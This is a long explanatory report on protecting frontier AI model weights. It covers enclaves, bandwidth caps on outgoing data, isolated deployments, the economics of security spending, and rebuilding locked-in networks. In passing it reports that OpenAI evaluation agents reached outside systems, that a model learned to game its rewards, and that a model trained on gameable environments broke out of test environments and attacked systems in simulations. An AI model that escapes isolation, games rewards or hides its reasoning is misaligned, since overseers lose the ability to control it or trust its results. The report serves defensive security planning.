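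A program can run in an enclave only if the lab has tested and signed it. A digital signature is a number computed from the program with a secret key. If an attacker changes one character of the program, the signature no longer matches and the machine will not run it. The rule also covers the small routines that run on the accelerators. Programmers therefore cannot work interactively in an enclave, typing commands and seeing the results immediately.

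A researcher would normally work in the outer network, where she could write an experiment and try it on a less sensitive model. To run it on the protected model, she would submit the code for testing and signing, and the results would come back over a deliberately slow line. Experiments written by AI models would run on confined machines in the outer network, so people wouldn't have to review each one in full first.

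### The cap on outgoing data

The slow line is there in case everything else fails. Hardware enforces the speed limit, so an attacker who controls all the software in the enclave still can't raise it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

If the weights take up W bytes and the line carries b bits per second, a thief needs at least

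t = 8W ÷ b

seconds to copy them. The table applies this to two terabytes of weights. The last column shows how many copies of the model could send out text at the same time, if each writes 50 tokens (short pieces of words) a second at four bytes per token.

| Cap | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Text streams the line can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 62,500 |
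| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 625 |
| 5 kilobits per second | about 100 years | 3 |

A cap of one megabit per second looks very safe, but a large lab might find it too low. If 2,000 researchers each ran ten AI agents on the protected model, they would need 32 megabits per second. A thief using all of that bandwidth could copy the weights in less than six days.

The lab can reduce what it sends. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, summarizing results inside the enclave, or having the protected model write only plans, which weaker models outside the enclave carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a stricter version, in which a weaker model writes the full text and the strongest model only answers its very short questions. Ordinary text also compresses much better than weights do. If the lab could compress its text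 to a fifth of its size, the same 20,000 agents would need 6.4 megabits per second, and stealing the weights at that rate would take 29 days.

Thieves can use compression too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a lab has to set its cap for the smaller copy a thief might accept. But a thief who uses the whole line will stop everyone else's work, and somebody is bound to notice. If he uses only a tenth of a one-megabit line, copying two terabytes will take five years, and by then the model will probably be obsolete.

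*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, goes further and argues that tolerating small leaks makes isolation much cheaper. It calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak at five kilobits per second. A lab may therefore be able to protect its weights without finding and blocking every faint signal.

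Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet chosen a number for the cap. They also say the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. That assumption seems safe for text, but less so for a model that produces a lot of video.

### What the cap does not protect

Algorithmic secrets, such as a better way to train a model, are tiny by comparison. A 50-kilobyte description would take 0.4 seconds to send at one megabit per second and 80 seconds at five kilobits per second.

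The outer network gives these secrets some protection, but only if researchers work inside it. A lab that wants to protect its methods as well as its weights therefore has to move most of its researchers into it, along with their code, documents and discussions. The new environment would then be almost a second lab and would lose much of the advantage of starting small.

Encryption keys are also small, typically 256 bits. The SL5 design requires people to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, so a thief who obtains a drive and its key has the weights without using the slow line. The cap also doesn't stop harmful data from coming in or an insider from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation.

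### Frontier models on disconnected machines

Companies have already put leading models on isolated systems. The best-known case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design lab in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a plan to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models there.

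*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, reports that OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards in May 2025, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. By August, the model was running on a classified network for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). It was the first time anyone had used OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind.

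People can do serious work with a leading model that has no internet connection. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory evidently found such a model useful. The laboratory's director for high-performance computing told Keating he was surprised how fast people came to depend on it, and a year into the partnership the laboratory reported that use had increased.

Venado is weaker evidence about moving an organization that didn't plan to move, because the plan had always been to put the machine on the secure network, as an associate director said in an earlier announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The move still cut off a number of scientific projects. Keating cites this as a major reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less secret science. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's latest chips,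 according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). An AI lab that divides its work between a sealed network and an open one may similarly have to pay for some of its machines twice.

Los Alamos isolates its systems mainly to protect nuclear secrets. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) likewise recommends air-gapped language models chiefly to keep users' data safe. The isolation at Los Alamos does protect the copy of o3's weights on Venado, but OpenAI was selling access to o3 from its ordinary systems at the same time, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. For the same reason, a lab gains little by isolating a model that has spent months on its old network, where someone may already have copied it. It would do better to train its next model in the new environment from the start.

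### Why developing a model is harder to isolate than running one

Venado runs a finished model. The weights don't change, the machine needs only a small set of programs, and the traffic across the boundary is mostly questions and answers. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights in an accelerator's memory, covers only running a finished model and leaves training to future work. One reason it gives is that a finished model stays the same over millions of requests.

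Purpose-built sites for this work seem feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run trained models behind data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. It says engineers could build these facilities today with proven technologies. If so, a lab could protect a finished model against the strongest states without solving all the problems of sealed research.

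During development, engineers change the training code from day to day, new data arrives in bulk, and the lab saves many intermediate copies of the weights. Researchers also need to inspect partly trained models to find out what went wrong. Each of these activities requires moving something into or out of the network or having close access to the weights. The SL5 design allows for all of them inside the network, but no public example comes close to showing that a leading lab can develop models this way.

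### Whether the new environment would stay isolated

Critics expect the openings to come back. Researchers will ask for a software package, a fresh set of web pages or a tool that a supplier maintains, and each request will be reasonable. Outside data can leave the holding area only after automatic checks, and people review at least some of what the checks flag. If the process takes a week, researchers will press for exceptions. The new network can build up security debt just as the old one did, although it starts with much less.

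Human feedback is a good example of the problem. Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months. At four kilobytes of text each, those exchanges averaged roughly 150 kilobits per second, which would fit easily under a one-megabit cap. But the SL5 Network has no outside connections, so either some 50,000 people would have to work inside it or the lab would have to do this part of training elsewhere. The second option would require taking the weights out or collecting feedback on a different model.

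Training across several sites may be impossible under these rules. Machines that train one model together usually exchange updates every few seconds, and the cap makes this far too slow between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative, in which some training runs could combine results once a day using drives carried between sites. A daily delivery of two terabytes moves as much data as a constant connection at 185 megabits per second, but each site would have to train for a day without updates from the others.

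A lab could avoid the problem by training at one very large site, if it can find the land and electricity. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether encryption could make long-distance lines safe enough against a state. If it could, they might be able to relax the rule.

A new environment would also use mostly the same chips, staff and suppliers as the old lab. Moving existing accelerators to a new building doesn't add the protections that their designers left out. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, so some of the equipment that a sealed environment would ideally use is still missing.

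Trusted people can also leak models. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe how the French company Mistral shared a model with a few other firms, and an employee of one of them leaked it. They propose that outside auditors examine models in secure rooms instead of receiving copies. This supports isolation, but they leave open whether working this way would cut productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

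Isolation can also fail through error or a determined attack. Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among attack routes. In July 2026, OpenAI evaluation agents that were supposed to be isolated reached outside systems. Kelley (2026) described the incident as an autonomous digital attack in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. A lab therefore has to keep testing the boundary after building it.

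Having real research teams use the SL5 Task Force's mock data centers could answer some of these questions. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to labs' heads of security, proposes a cheaper trial in which a lab opens a new office where employees who now work from home could try working on an air-gapped network. Like Aschenbrenner, its author expects a switch forced by an emergency to reduce productivity much more than a planned one. A trial of a few months would at least show how many exceptions researchers ask for and which ones they can't work without.

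## The view that postponing security spending can be rational

Hardening efforts, pilot sites and new networks use money and engineers that a lab could put to other work. Economists who study security therefore ask whether protecting a system now would cost less than the losses it would prevent, and whether the same protection might be better value next year, rather than assuming that leaving it unprotected is a mistake.

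A young company has clear reasons to postpone security spending. It may go bankrupt before anyone attacks it, in which case the spending will have protected nothing. Most of its early systems are experiments, and it will soon discard many of them. It doesn't yet know who its attackers will be or what they will want, so it may buy the wrong protection. Security tools also tend to improve. A company with two years of cash that spends six months' worth of it on security may make bankruptcy more likely without preventing any thefts.

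### How much protection is worth buying

The best-known method for setting a security budget comes from two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their model covers one set of information, such as a customer list, over a single period. It uses these quantities:

- λ is the money the company loses if a breach happens.
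- t is the probability that somebody attacks.
- L = t × λ is the potential loss. Unlike the L used earlier for the harm from a theft, it already includes the chance of an attack.
- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company buys no more protection.
- z is the amount the company spends on extra protection.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds once the company has spent z.

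If the company spends nothing, its expected loss is vL. The net benefit of spending z is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, applies this rule in steps of $1 million. One of its examples is a database worth $80 million with a 60% chance of a breach. The first million reduces the expected loss by $36 million, the second by $6.7 million, the third by $2.3 million and the fourth by $1.1 million. A fifth would reduce it by only about $0.6 million, so the company stops at four.

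To get an exact answer, Gordon and Loeb needed a formula for S. They assumed that more spending always helps, but that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. One family of formulas that fits is

S(z, v) = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose that L is $400,000, v is 0.5, β is 1 and α is 0.00001, which means that spending $100,000 would halve the chance of a successful attack. The expected loss is $200,000, and the best amount to spend is

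z* = (√(vαL) − 1) ÷ α = (√2 − 1) × 100,000 ≈ $41,400

This is about 21% of the expected loss. An attack would still have a 35% chance of success, which the company accepts because further protection would cost more than it saved.

With these values of v and α, the formula also gives an optimal spend of zero whenever the potential loss is $200,000 or less. A start-up with little worth stealing can therefore wait, but it should begin spending as its information becomes more valuable. If its potential loss grew to $400 million, it should spend about $4.4 million, which would cut an attack's chance of success to roughly 1%.

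In the other family of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and the same $400,000 at stake, the company should spend money only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is safe enough already, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. An AI lab might conclude that parts of its old network are too exposed to be worth repairing. That would strengthen the argument for moving the weights elsewhere, since they are too valuable to leave there.

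### The 37% limit and where it fails

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

The 37% figure is easiest to explain for the second family, in which each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. If a is the rate at which risk falls per dollar, and x = avL, then the best spending as a share of the expected loss is (ln x) ÷ x. This share is zero when x is 1, rises to 1/e, or about 37%, when x reaches e, and then falls as the potential loss grows. The 37% is therefore a ceiling, and most companies in the model should spend much less.

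*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) explains that mathematicians later showed the limit holds more widely. The limit applies whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

A company can, however, remove some threats completely by spending a fixed sum. Willemson examined these in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. Spending a large share of the expected loss may be worthwhile against such a threat, because the last part of the spending ends it. He found cases within Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition about how smoothly risk falls, that amount approached 100%.

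The earlier example of a state attacking a lab with ten gaps also breaks the rule. If the state has a 30% chance of using each gap, closing the first one lowers its overall chance of getting in from 97% to 96%, while closing the last lowers it from 30% to zero. If every gap costs the same to close, the lab should close all ten or none, and closing all ten is worthwhile if the total cost is less than the expected loss. In practice the last gaps are harder to find, so they probably cost more to close. A lab that can't afford to close all ten might do better, against this one attacker, to spend its money elsewhere.

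Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. If each attempt costs c and success is worth G, the attacker gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − e^(−c/G). In one of their examples, an attempt costs $10,000 and success is worth $100,000, so the defender must lower that chance to about 10%. If a model were worth $10 billion to a state and each attempt cost $10 million, the lab would have to lower it to about 0.1%. The defender's best level of spending can approach the whole potential loss. It can also drop abruptly from the full price of deterrence to zero, because a company that can't afford to deter the attacker may gain little from trying.

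The original model also leaves out that protection lasts. In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) assume that protection loses a fraction δ of its value each year and that the company's money could earn a return r elsewhere. A dollar's worth of protection then costs r + δ a year rather than a full dollar. If r is 5%, δ is 20% and the example's $200,000 expected loss recurs every year, then the company should hold about $183,000 worth of protection, more than four times the original answer, and spend $37,000 a year to maintain it.

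A start-up that rebuilds its systems every year has a δ close to 1, which brings the answer back to roughly $41,400. The claim that early systems aren't worth protecting therefore depends mostly on δ being high. It weakens once a lab keeps its systems for several years, which is also when they become harder to retrofit.

### Waiting as an option

A company that waits saves money and can also learn something before it commits. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn made this argument in 2003, treating the right to invest later as an option that has value. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, repeats their example.

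A company can pay a nonrefundable $1 million to hire security consultants for the rest of the year. The consultants will prevent losses of either $200,000 or $40,000 a month, with equal probability. After one month, the company will know which figure is right.

If it hires them immediately, it can expect to save $120,000 a month for twelve months, or $1.44 million, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the higher figure turns out to be right. They will then save $2.2 million over eleven months, or $1.2 million after the fee. The chance of this is one in two, so waiting is worth $600,000 on average. The option to wait is worth the difference, $160,000.

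The option is worth more when the company is more uncertain and when it can't recover the money, and less when the company can learn without waiting. In a second version of the example, other companies share what they know about attacks, so the company can predict which figure is right with 85% accuracy. It can then act at once on a bad forecast and wait only after a good one, a strategy worth $646,000. Always waiting is better only if the forecasts are less than about 72% accurate.

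Expecting better technology can also be a reason to wait. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that an expected technological shift can lower the optimal level of current spending. An AI lab might hope for better-protected accelerators in the next generation, or for AI agents that can safely rewrite old code. But the same progress helps attackers, and Anthropic expects models to improve faster than defenses.

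The example is a poor fit for stolen weights, because a theft can go unnoticed and a lab might learn nothing from a month without an alarm. If the company in the example learned nothing from the month, it would do better to hire the consultants immediately, since waiting would lower its expected gain from $440,000 to $320,000.

The company in this example can also recover from a bad month. But if waiting that month carried even a one in 6,250 chance of a $1 billion theft that the consultants would have prevented, the expected loss would be $160,000, which would cancel the entire value of the option to wait. Waiting makes most sense for threats that cause frequent, modest and visible losses, because a lab can learn from them at little cost.

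### What companies do in practice

Gordon and colleagues also looked at how companies make these decisions. They interviewed executives, surveyed a larger group, and studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security firm RSA, and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

Companies in the case studies increased their security spending immediately and substantially after a breach. Target, for example, said it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-based payment cards and card readers. In the survey, the share of the computing budget spent on security was associated with a company's size and whether it had recently suffered a major breach. The interviewed executives reported shares between 3% and 12%.

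A company would behave this way if it were waiting rationally for information, but also if it had neglected security until a breach embarrassed it. One way to tell the two cases apart would be to check whether managers had decided beforehand what evidence would make them spend more. Target had not neglected security entirely, since it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it over several years.

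The case studies can't show how often waiting is the better choice, because Gordon and colleagues chose only companies that had suffered breaches and left out any that postponed the same measures without suffering one. All four were also large, established businesses, so they are weak evidence about a young company whose staff and systems double every year or two. Measuring how fast repair costs grow at such companies would require a study that followed them over time.

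The survey also casts some doubt on the formulas. Companies of every kind had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost them, and chief financial officers were less optimistic about it than the executives in charge of computing and security. Without an estimate of L, a company can't calculate the 37% figure.

Major breaches often reduced a company's earnings for the year but usually had no significant long-term effect on its finances, including its stock price. Postponing security spending therefore looks sensible for shareholders. Customers have less reason to be reassured, because their losses don't affect the stock price unless they sue or leave.

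### Building protection in now or adding it later

A simple example shows what the decision to postpone depends on. Suppose a lab has 100 systems, builds another 100 after one year and another 200 after two years. Building protection into a new system costs $20,000. The lab can do this from the start, or it can wait until the end of the third year and retrofit every system at m times that cost, where m is the retrofit multiplier. Each unprotected system causes an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and the lab discounts future costs by 10% a year.

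Three totals, all in today's money, settle the matter. B is the cost of building protection in from the start. C is what the work would cost at the end of the third year if it were no more expensive per system than before. H is the expected loss during the delay. Waiting is cheaper if m × C + H is less than B, so the break-even multiplier is

m* = (B − H) ÷ C

The table compares an established lab with a fragile start-up that builds systems at the same pace. The start-up has a 30% chance of shutting down each year and scraps half its systems before it would have to retrofit them.

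| | Established lab | Fragile start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Building protection in (B) | $7.1 million | $4.9 million |
| Adding it later, if m were 1 (C) | $6.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Expected loss while waiting (H) | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Break-even multiplier (m*) | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Total cost of waiting if m is 3 | $18.6 million | $3.4 million |

The established lab should build protection in unless a retrofit costs almost the same per system. It gains little from delay because three-quarters of its systems don't exist yet, so it would pay for most of the protection later anyway. At a multiplier of three, waiting costs it $11.5 million more. At the same multiplier, the start-up saves about $1.4 million by waiting, because it will probably close before the retrofit is due and won't have to retrofit systems it has scrapped.

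These numbers are all invented, and the multiplier is the hardest to guess. It also differs between measures. Hardware login keys for staff will cost little more per person in three years than they do now, but shielding a hall already full of machines may cost many times as much as shielding an empty one. A lab that wanted to postpone spending sensibly would therefore decide measure by measure and build in those with high multipliers from the start. It could also lower the multiplier cheaply by recording what each system connects to and who is responsible for it.

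Postponing security spending can stop making sense for the start-up if it has something valuable to steal. Suppose the theft of its model would do $1 billion of harm. Protection that lowered the chance of theft by even 0.08 percentage points a year, or about one in 1,300, would cancel out the $1.4 million saved by waiting. An AI company can train a model worth that much while it is still small, short of cash and likely to scrap its systems. It then has the same reasons to wait as other start-ups, but also an established lab's reasons to invest in security now.

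### Losses that fall on other people

That calculation counts the full $1 billion, whoever suffers the harm. A lab deciding for itself would count only its own losses.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that security often fails because the people who could prevent a loss are not the people who bear it. In one of his examples, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. British banks therefore had less reason to prevent fraud and became careless. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed likewise gave little or no thought to the harm a breach at their company might do to others.

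If a state or a criminal group steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, most of the victims will have no connection to the lab. Suppose the expected loss is $100 million for the lab and $900 million for everyone else. The 37% rule would limit the lab's spending to $37 million if it considered only its own loss, but to $368 million if it considered everyone's. Krutilla and colleagues report that once the harm to others is more than about 1.72 times the company's own expected loss, the most that society would want the company to spend is higher than that entire loss. A lab that applied the rule only to its own losses could therefore spend far too little.

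Governments could change this by making labs pay for the harm or by paying for some of the security themselves. Executives in the survey said that shared costs, grants and tax breaks would do the most to increase their spending, while those interviewed strongly opposed further regulation. Companies can be expected to prefer subsidies to rules, but these responses suggest that money is part of what holds them back.

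As Nevo noted, competition gives labs another reason to wait. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish calls the situation a tragedy of the commons. For example, two labs might each stand to gain $50 million in sales by skipping security while the other pays for it. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage and both are easier to steal from. Each may still prefer to skip it, whatever the other does.

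*Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos et al., 2018) points out that security can also help a company compete. A bank may refuse to buy from an AI company that can't protect the bank's data. The incentive to protect model weights is probably weaker, since customers can't easily check how secure a lab's weights are and their service would continue after a theft.

Competition also undermines the idea of delay as an option, because an option to invest later is valuable only if the company will use it. A lab that postpones security this month because a rival is about to release a better model will probably have a similar reason to postpone it next month. The lab could make its plan to invest later more believable by setting aside the money and writing down now what would end the delay, such as a model reaching a certain level of ability.

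Gordon and Loeb did not design their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume that a company cares only about the average outcome, so that a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. But a $10 billion loss would bankrupt a company with $5 billion and leave other people to bear the rest. The company's own expected loss is therefore only $50 million, half the total, and it has the least reason, relative to the harm, to prevent the worst outcomes.

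The probability of such a theft is also very uncertain. If informed people put the yearly chance of a $10 billion theft anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the expected loss is between $10 million and $500 million, and the 37% limit is between $3.7 million and $184 million. A lab can justify very different budgets depending on which probability it chooses, and there are few known thefts of model weights to inform that choice.

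## Whether a network and codebase in use can be rebuilt

Whether a lab can sensibly postpone protection depends heavily on the retrofit multiplier. For a lab's network and code, the multiplier rises as more systems rely on the part that needs changing. Engineers call this architectural lock-in, where an early design stays in place because so much later work depends on it, even after everyone agrees it was a poor choice.

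### How a design gets locked in

A company might build a storage service without passwords because only colleagues can reach it. The service then answers any request from inside the company's network. To fix this later, engineers must give a credential to every program that reads from the store, then refuse requests without one. They can't refuse any requests until the last program has its credential, so for months the service accepts both kinds, and an intruder can keep sending requests without a credential. Even a lab that has converted 95% of the programs has gained almost no protection. Google had the same problem on a far larger scale when it stopped trusting its own office network.

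The last few programs are often ones that nobody knew about. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) drew on experience at Google to apply Cunningham's idea of debt to machine learning. It called programs that silently use another system's output "undeclared consumers" and noted that they are hard to detect unless the system has something like access restrictions. If a lab had restricted access from the start, it would also have the list of users it now needs to add those restrictions.

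Very little of the code in a machine-learning system does the learning. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be 95% glue code, which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. Data preparation grows one step at a time into what they called a pipeline jungle, full of intermediate files. Old experiments stay in the live program as branches that nobody uses. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code of this kind behaved unexpectedly.

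The paper reports experience rather than measurements, is about upkeep rather than theft, and predates today's language models. But the mechanisms it describes don't depend on the type of model, and a lab that trains large models has even more machinery around them. The paper also says that scrapping a pipeline jungle and starting again, though a major effort, can dramatically reduce later costs.

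Sharing machines also makes a network harder to rebuild. Idle accelerators are expensive, so a lab has good reason to run small experiments and its largest training runs on one cluster, with one storage system that every job can read. To separate them later, the lab has to change every script that contains the storage system's address. After the split, spare machines on one side can no longer run jobs for the other when it is busy.

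Research software often assumes an open internet connection. A program may fetch a dataset the first time it runs, send progress charts to an outside website, or install the newest version of a package whenever a job starts. Each package brings in others, whose authors the lab has probably never heard of.

In December 2022 the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, announced that an attacker had put a malicious package on a public index under the name of one of PyTorch's components. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux got the fake component. It collected files, including login keys, and sent them out disguised as the queries a computer makes to find a website's address.

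Long chains of packages make a malicious update more likely. If a lab uses 300 packages and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a malicious update in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The lab can freeze every package at a version it has checked, but it then misses later fixes.

### Blocking outbound traffic, from start to finish

Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. The rule takes a few lines of configuration, but most of the work is finding out what it will break.

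The team starts by recording every connection that leaves the cluster for 30 days. Each record shows an address, a time and an amount of data, but not what the connection was for. One address may serve thousands of websites, and several jobs may share a machine, so engineers have to match the records against name lookups and the job schedule. Suppose they end up with 400 destinations.

The list will be incomplete, because some jobs run rarely. If a job connects at random, on average once every k days, the chance that T days of recording miss it is

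e^(−T/k)

If a job connects about once every 90 days, 30 days of recording has a 72% chance of missing it. If the cluster has 40 such jobs, about 29 won't be on the list. The team would have to record for about 270 days to get the chance of missing each job below 5%, and an attacker could still send data out during that time.

Next, the team looks for the person who needs each destination, but some of those people have left. When nobody answers, engineers sometimes run a "scream test", in which they cut the connection for an hour and wait for complaints. The test only detects jobs that run during that hour.

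Then they replace what they can. They set up an internal copy of the package index, download the common datasets, and run their own version of the charting website. Jobs that used to install packages when they started now get a complete, prebuilt set of software. Somebody has to approve new packages, because an internal index that fetches anything on request would have delivered the fake PyTorch component.

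The team now turns on the rules in observation mode. The firewall still lets everything through but records what it would have blocked, and owners get a few weeks to fix their jobs. This avoids many surprises, but it doesn't stop an attacker and can help one who is already inside. The attacker's traffic appears in the records with everyone else's, so a team that approves whatever it has seen before will approve the attacker's connection too.

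Enforcement begins with a few machines and new jobs, and reaches the largest training runs last. Some jobs fail immediately, and these are the easiest to deal with. Others fail late, for example when they try to save results to an outside store after two days of work. A job may also wait several minutes for a website it can no longer reach, then continue with an old copy of a file and give the researcher a wrong result without an error message.

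Large training runs are especially fragile because thousands of accelerators work in step, so one waiting machine can hold up the rest. If 10,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each and stand idle for six hours, the lab loses $120,000. The people responsible for the run will want the rule that caused the delay lifted immediately, and their manager will probably agree.

Exceptions begin this way, and they are often wider than necessary. Suppose a job has to save files to the lab's account at a cloud company. The quickest exception allows traffic to that company's storage service, where an attacker can also open an account. A narrower rule would check which account the files go to, but it takes longer to write.

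Exceptions also last longer than the need for them, because a researcher who lets one expire risks breaking her own work and gains nothing. A lab that grants five a week will have about 65 in force if each expires after 13 weeks, but 520 after two years if none expire. These exceptions become a second set of undocumented dependencies, and each is a hole in the lab's firewall.

Giving each exception an expiry date, a named owner and a single permitted destination would prevent much of this. Anthropic introduced its default block while it continued to train and sell models, so a running lab can evidently make the change. Anthropic hasn't published how many exceptions it allows or how much work the block disrupted. Those figures would be better evidence of the protection than the date the rule took effect.

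### A month without changes

When Anthropic froze its production reinforcement learning environments in April 2026, it was dealing with debt much like the kind Sculley and colleagues had described. Signs of trouble had been visible since February, when Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. Automated checks covered every environment, but a person had to resolve each warning, which helps explain why the company couldn't keep up.

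Anthropic then found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Engineers traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind the environments. While searching, they also found the messy code that helped lead to the freeze.

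They froze all changes for about a month, which gave them a fixed target. They also introduced an agreed specification for rewards and environments, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before training could use it again. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in production, for faults ranging from rewards that a model could game to broken tasks and misconfiguration.

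Faults like these can make a model itself a threat to the lab's security. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had gamed or could game. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems.

A lab can freeze one part of its systems and rebuild it while the rest keeps working. In the backlog formula, the freeze reduces g, the number of new tasks, to zero for that part. This suits software that one company controls completely and can leave unchanged for a month. A network that carries customers' traffic, or storage that every team writes to, would be much harder to freeze. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after the July incidents, but some were still waiting for a person to review them at the end of August.

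### Two large rewrites in 2026

Software engineers have traditionally advised against rewriting a large program from scratch, because the work takes years and the old program can't improve much in the meantime. AI agents have weakened the case for that advice. Jarred Sumner, who created Anthropic's program for running JavaScript code, Bun, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that this would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no other improvements during that time, and says he would never have done it that way.

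He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others saw only the finished change and had to find reasons it was wrong. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days. None of it worked yet, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to pass its tests.

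GitHub gradually moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. The old and new code worked side by side, so the company kept releasing new versions throughout (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Toub, who led the work, says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). He estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026). Microsoft also moved the software behind Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while it was live (Jaloza, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, 2026).

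| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines before, about 780,000 after | More than 800,000 lines after |
| Method | Everything at once | In pieces, through 128 sets of changes |
| Time | 11 days, then 14 weeks to a stable release | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 before the merge | About $120,000 |

Before these projects, *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticized a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one million lines per engineer per month. The post called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize millions of lines within months. Sumner's project averaged about 1.5 million lines a month up to the merge, when the new code replaced the old in the main version. Counted to the first stable release in Rust on 20 August (Bun, 2026), the rate was about 150,000 lines a month, with several people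 working on it. That is still very fast, and Anthropic's own Claude Code had been using the new version since June.

Both projects suggest that AI can greatly lower the retrofit multiplier for code. Bun was an unusually good candidate, however. Its test suite had more than a million checks and was written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so the agents could always find out whether they had broken something.

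A lab's network has no such test suite, because nobody has written down what each team relies on. Agents can help write one. They can search all of a lab's code for outside addresses, guess who owns each one from the editing history, and prepare replacements, which would shorten the outbound-traffic project by weeks. But they can't make a quarterly job run sooner, and somebody must still decide whether a researcher who has always had a connection should keep it.

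### Whether a faster rewrite is a more secure one

Sumner's agents copied the old program's behavior as closely as possible, which is the least risky way to rewrite a program. This is also the main limitation for security debt, because if agents translate a storage service that trusts everyone on the network, the new service will too. Removing that trust means changing what the service does, so the old tests no longer define correct behavior.

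Changing the language can still remove some flaws. Rust's compiler rejects most code that might use memory after the program has released it, an error that hackers often exploit. In one case, the agents copied a counting error from the Zig code. The Rust program crashed when it reached the error. The old version for Mac and Linux could have written past the end of its memory, which is more dangerous. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give all its usual guarantees.

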